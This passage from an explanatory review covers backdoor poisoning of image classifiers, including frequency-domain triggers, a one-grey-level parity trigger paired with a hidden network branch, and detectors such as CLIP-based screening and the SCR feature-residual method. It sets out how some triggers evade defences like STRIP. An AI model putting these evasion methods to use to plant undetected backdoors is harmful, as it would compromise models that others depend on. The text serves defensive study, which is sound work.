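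After the researchers retrained the detector on images with this smooth trigger, its accuracy on them reached 82.5%, and it detected 89.4% of images with other smoothed triggers it hadn't seen. The smooth trigger therefore made screening harder but didn't defeat it. An error rate of about one in six would still produce thousands of mistakes in a large dataset.

Some existing triggers avoid the original test without being designed to. A uniform colour shift changes only D(0, 0), which represents the average colour. WaNet's warp blends neighbouring pixel values, which tends to remove fine detail. A half-pixel shift, for example, replaces each pixel with the average of two neighbours, so a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels disappears. A detector that checks for too much fine detail would miss this, though a different one could check for too little.

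Later attackers chose their frequencies deliberately. Wang and colleagues explain that the finer of FTrojan's two waves is harder for people to see, while the medium one better survives filters that remove fine detail. They report that FTrojan evades or weakens defences that look for anomalies in the frequency domain.

A program that examines a whole class at once might do better against such fixed waves. In the earlier example, stripes of up to 6 grey levels in 500 of a class's 5,000 images could not be made out in the class's average image. But if the stripes match one of the DCT's waves, all their energy goes into one number, the strength of that wave, which rises by 136 in each poisoned image and by 13.6 in the class average. Chance would move this average by only about 0.8, given the energies assumed above for a typical photograph and a wave 12 times as fine as the coarsest. The stripes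 would stand out clearly in the average spectrum.

Both attackers and defenders still manipulate image frequencies. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a defence that removes the highest frequencies suppresses a trigger made of single-pixel squares, but a coarser version largely survives. *3S-Attack* (2025) builds its trigger from frequencies that a classifier already uses to recognise the target class, so that the trigger resembles ordinary image content. As a defence, *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adds noise to the frequencies that a patch disturbs most, to make a shared model less sensitive to triggers.

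A defence that works against one type of trigger therefore may not work against others. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences tuned for compact patches can fail badly against blends and frequency-based triggers.

### Exposing a one-level change by counting

A very small residual can still leave an obvious numerical pattern. The attack in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) changes no pixel value by more than one grey level.

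The attacker divides each pixel value by 255, as training software commonly does, then multiplies it by 10,000 and rounds the result. If the result is odd, the attacker changes the original value by one to make it even. For example, a pixel of 120 gives 4,706 and stays as it is. A pixel of 121 gives 4,745, so the attacker changes it to 122, which gives 4,784. One of the two neighbouring values always works, so the attacker can make every rescaled value even. A variant could make nearly all of them odd.

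About half of the pixel values change by one level, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.5 and a PSNR of about 51 dB. At a gain of 20, the residual has a maximum value of only 20, so it looks almost black.

Yet a short program can find this trigger by counting even values, without the original image. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. In a clean photograph, about half of the rescaled values, or 1,536, should be even. If the values were independent, chance would usually move this count by less than 60. In a poisoned image, nearly all 3,072 values are even.

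The program has to count the rescaled values, because the original pixel values show no imbalance between even and odd. Of the 256 possible pixel values, 126 give an even result when rescaled, and 63 of those are even. But an inspector who doesn't know about the multiplication can still notice that the other 130 values never occur.

Pure black and pure white both give even results, so a clean picture of a handwritten digit on a black background could look poisoned. The program should ignore these two values.

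A similar check, counting the different values in each colour channel, should expose BppAttack. Its default setting leaves at most 32 values per channel, even after dithering, while a channel of an ordinary 32×32 photograph has 1,024 pixels and often contains more than a hundred different values. The count would separate most poisoned images from clean ones as long as the files are saved without loss, although simple graphics also use few colours.

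Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe their triggers as "undetectable through both manual visual inspection and advanced detection tools". For visual inspection, they offer example images and similarity scores. They tested four automated tools, none of which examines the distribution of pixel values:

- STRIP overlays other pictures on an image and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable.
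- SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and also checks the stability of the prediction.
- Grad-CAM maps the regions that influence a prediction.
- Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answers.

Overlaying another picture scrambles the pattern of even values, so STRIP deactivates the backdoor before testing for it. Multiplying the pixel values probably often does the same. The results support the claim that these four tools miss the trigger, but not the much broader claim that software can't detect it.

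When the researchers poisoned 10% or 20% of the training data with this trigger, an ordinary network failed to learn a lasting backdoor. Their attack instead adds a branch to the network that multiplies the input by 10,000, counts the even results and disrupts the prediction when there are enough of them. Anyone who can inspect the network's structure could find that branch, but the researchers assume that the user can't.

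### Vision-language models as inspectors

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they might be able to judge whether a picture looks altered or has the wrong label. Wahida and colleagues tested this directly by having five AI models vote, but the test was too small to establish a low false-alarm rate.

Some tools compare an image with its label. *TraceGuard* (2026) cites one called VDC, which uses multimodal language models to find inconsistencies between the two. This check could expose dirty-label attacks but not clean-label ones.

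*Proactive Adversarial Defense* (2024) looks for the trigger itself using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP converts images and text into lists of features that a program can compare. The method keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts an artificial text prompt to help separate clean images from backdoored ones, including images with triggers that were not in the method's training data.

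Since CLIP's weights don't change, the method can use only the differences that CLIP's image features already contain. CLIP learned these features by matching pictures with descriptions, and no description depends on whether a pixel's value is 121 or 122. A vision-language model might therefore recognise an out-of-place sticker but miss a one-level change in pixel values that a few lines of code would find.

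### Faint triggers and traces inside the model

A classifier computes a list of internal features for each image before choosing a class. If it has learned a backdoor, the features of images with the trigger may form a separate group. The backdoor may also depend on a few unusually influential channels, the parts of a network that each respond to a particular pattern.

Tajalli and colleagues measured both these traces, or footprints, and the image changes described earlier for 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. The table shows each attack's average rank among all the results, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest.

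| Attack | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack changed the images least, but its traces inside the model were about as large as those of the visible BadNets patch. Adap-Patch was least conspicuous in the features, and Grond was least conspicuous in the parameters.

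Within a dataset, the measures of image change had an average rank correlation of −0.09 with the feature measures and −0.28 with the parameter measures. A faint residual is therefore almost useless for judging whether an attack is well hidden inside the model.

The negative figures are only weak evidence that hiding a trigger in the image makes it more conspicuous in the model. There were only ten attacks, and results from the same attack resemble each other. When the researchers allowed for this, using all the datasets together, the 95% confidence intervals included zero for both features (−0.41 to 0.24) and parameters (−0.41 to 0.07).

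Total pixel change (L1) does have a clearly negative correlation with TUP, a measure that detects channels that are both influential and unusually responsive to the trigger. Attacks with a smaller L1 tend to score higher on TUP. This may be partly because TUP divides a channel's response in the backdoored model by its response in a clean model, and a fainter trigger usually causes a weaker response in the clean model.

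A small feature footprint can also mean that the backdoor failed. Only two of Adap-Patch's eight combinations had a success rate of at least 60%. To check this, the researchers retrained one of the successful versions 14 times, and its footprint stayed small on two of the three measures. But the smallest footprint came from an attack that worked only 41.6% of the time.

These footprints can be detected in principle, but a defender might not find them. All but one of the feature and parameter measures require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, and a defender normally has neither.

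### Is a visible patch well hidden inside the model?

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* rates BadNets well hidden inside the model despite its visible patch, and FTrojan conspicuous even though its trigger is nearly invisible.

The study uses mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another. At several stages of training, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the model's features and the input image, and between those features and the model's prediction. They compared the values for the target class with the average for the other classes to produce a score, which is lower when the target class behaves more like the others.

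| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | House numbers, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.282 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
| WaNet | 0.400 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| Blend | 0.444 | 0.540 | 0.615 |
| Clean-label attack | 0.528 | 0.465 | 0.493 |
| FTrojan | 0.550 | – | – |

For the clean-label attack, the researchers poisoned 25%, 10% and 25% of the target class instead. BadNets has the best score only in the first column, and they tested FTrojan only in that setting.

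The two studies disagree about BadNets because they measure different things. According to the information-bottleneck study, when a small patch is added to a picture of a dog, the network keeps information about both the dog and the patch. The features of poisoned images therefore contain more information about the input than those of clean images, but about as much about the model's prediction. Blending another picture into the image disrupts the dog, so the network keeps little except the trigger, and the features contain less information about both the input and the prediction. BadNets gets its better score from the information about the prediction. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its target class differs from the others much less than Blend's does on that measure (0.174 against 0.496), but about as much in information about the input (0.390 against 0.392).

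Tajalli and colleagues measured whether the poisoned images are separate from the clean ones, and a group can be completely separate without containing an unusual amount of information. For example, adding 100 to one feature of every poisoned image would move the whole group far from the clean images, but the features would reveal exactly as much as before about which poisoned image the network had seen. The information-bottleneck study's plots show the BadNets images as a distinct cluster, which agrees with Tajalli and colleagues. "Well hidden" is therefore a fair description of BadNets only when the defender monitors how much the features reveal about the prediction, because a defender who looks for clusters could find it easily.

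### Finding poisoned images by a shared shift

*SCR* (2026) turns separation in the features into a practical detector. It uses a residual too, but subtracts lists of features instead of pixels, and it estimates the missing clean version from trusted images. It works in six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset, even though it may learn the backdoor.
2. Record the classifier's features for every suspect image and for a small set of trusted clean images, by default 30 per class.
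3. For each suspect image, find the weighted average of the trusted images in the same class that comes closest to its features. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
4. Subtract this average from the image's features. The remainder is the feature residual.
5. In each class, look for a group of images whose residuals all shift in the same direction. Select a class for closer inspection only if its shift is much stronger than those of other classes.
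6. In the selected classes, measure how far each image's residual extends in the shared direction. Flag the image if it goes further than the trusted images would be expected to.

An example with three features shows why a residual's direction matters. Suppose two trusted images have the features (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and a poisoned image has the features (1, 3, 2). The closest average of the trusted images is (1, 3, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2). For an unusual but clean image with the features (4, 3, 0), the closest average is (2.5, 1.5, 0) and the residual is (1.5, 1.5, 0), which is slightly longer. A program that flagged the longest residual would choose the clean image. But if many other images in the class also shift along the third feature, the program can learn that direction, in which the poisoned image scores 2 and the clean one scores 0.

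The tests on real datasets confirm that residual size alone is a poor guide:

| Dataset | Attacks tested | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Poisoned images found by residual size alone | Trusted images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 70.2% | 300 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 3,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 6,000 |

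SCR found every BppAttack image on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.56%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, it would flag 500 poisoned and about 277 clean images, so 64% of the flagged images would be poisoned. People did no better than guessing in the BppAttack paper's own test. SCR also found all the FTrojan images and 98.2% of the BadNets images on CIFAR-10, although the information-bottleneck study rated these two attacks very differently.

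Removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the average attack success rate to below 1% on all three datasets. SCR flagged nothing in the original, unpoisoned datasets.

These results come from the method's inventors and cover only attacks with a success rate above 80%. The need for trusted images is also a serious limitation. Thirty per class is 6% of CIFAR-100, and someone has to be sure they are clean. If some contained the trigger, step 3 could reproduce its effect on the features, and the subtraction would remove the evidence.

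SCR also assumes a single target class, because step 5 relies on one class standing out from the others. Without this step, the false-alarm rate rose to between 47% and 63%. An attack like IU, which plants a trigger for every class, might leave no class that stands out.

The researchers also tested an attack designed to evade SCR, but the averages above don't include it. To avoid step 5, an attacker would have to prevent the poisoned images from shifting the features in a common direction. Changing the pixels differently in each image isn't enough. SCR found all the CIFAR-10 images with sample-specific noise, which suggests that the classifier had learned to respond to the different patterns in a similar way.
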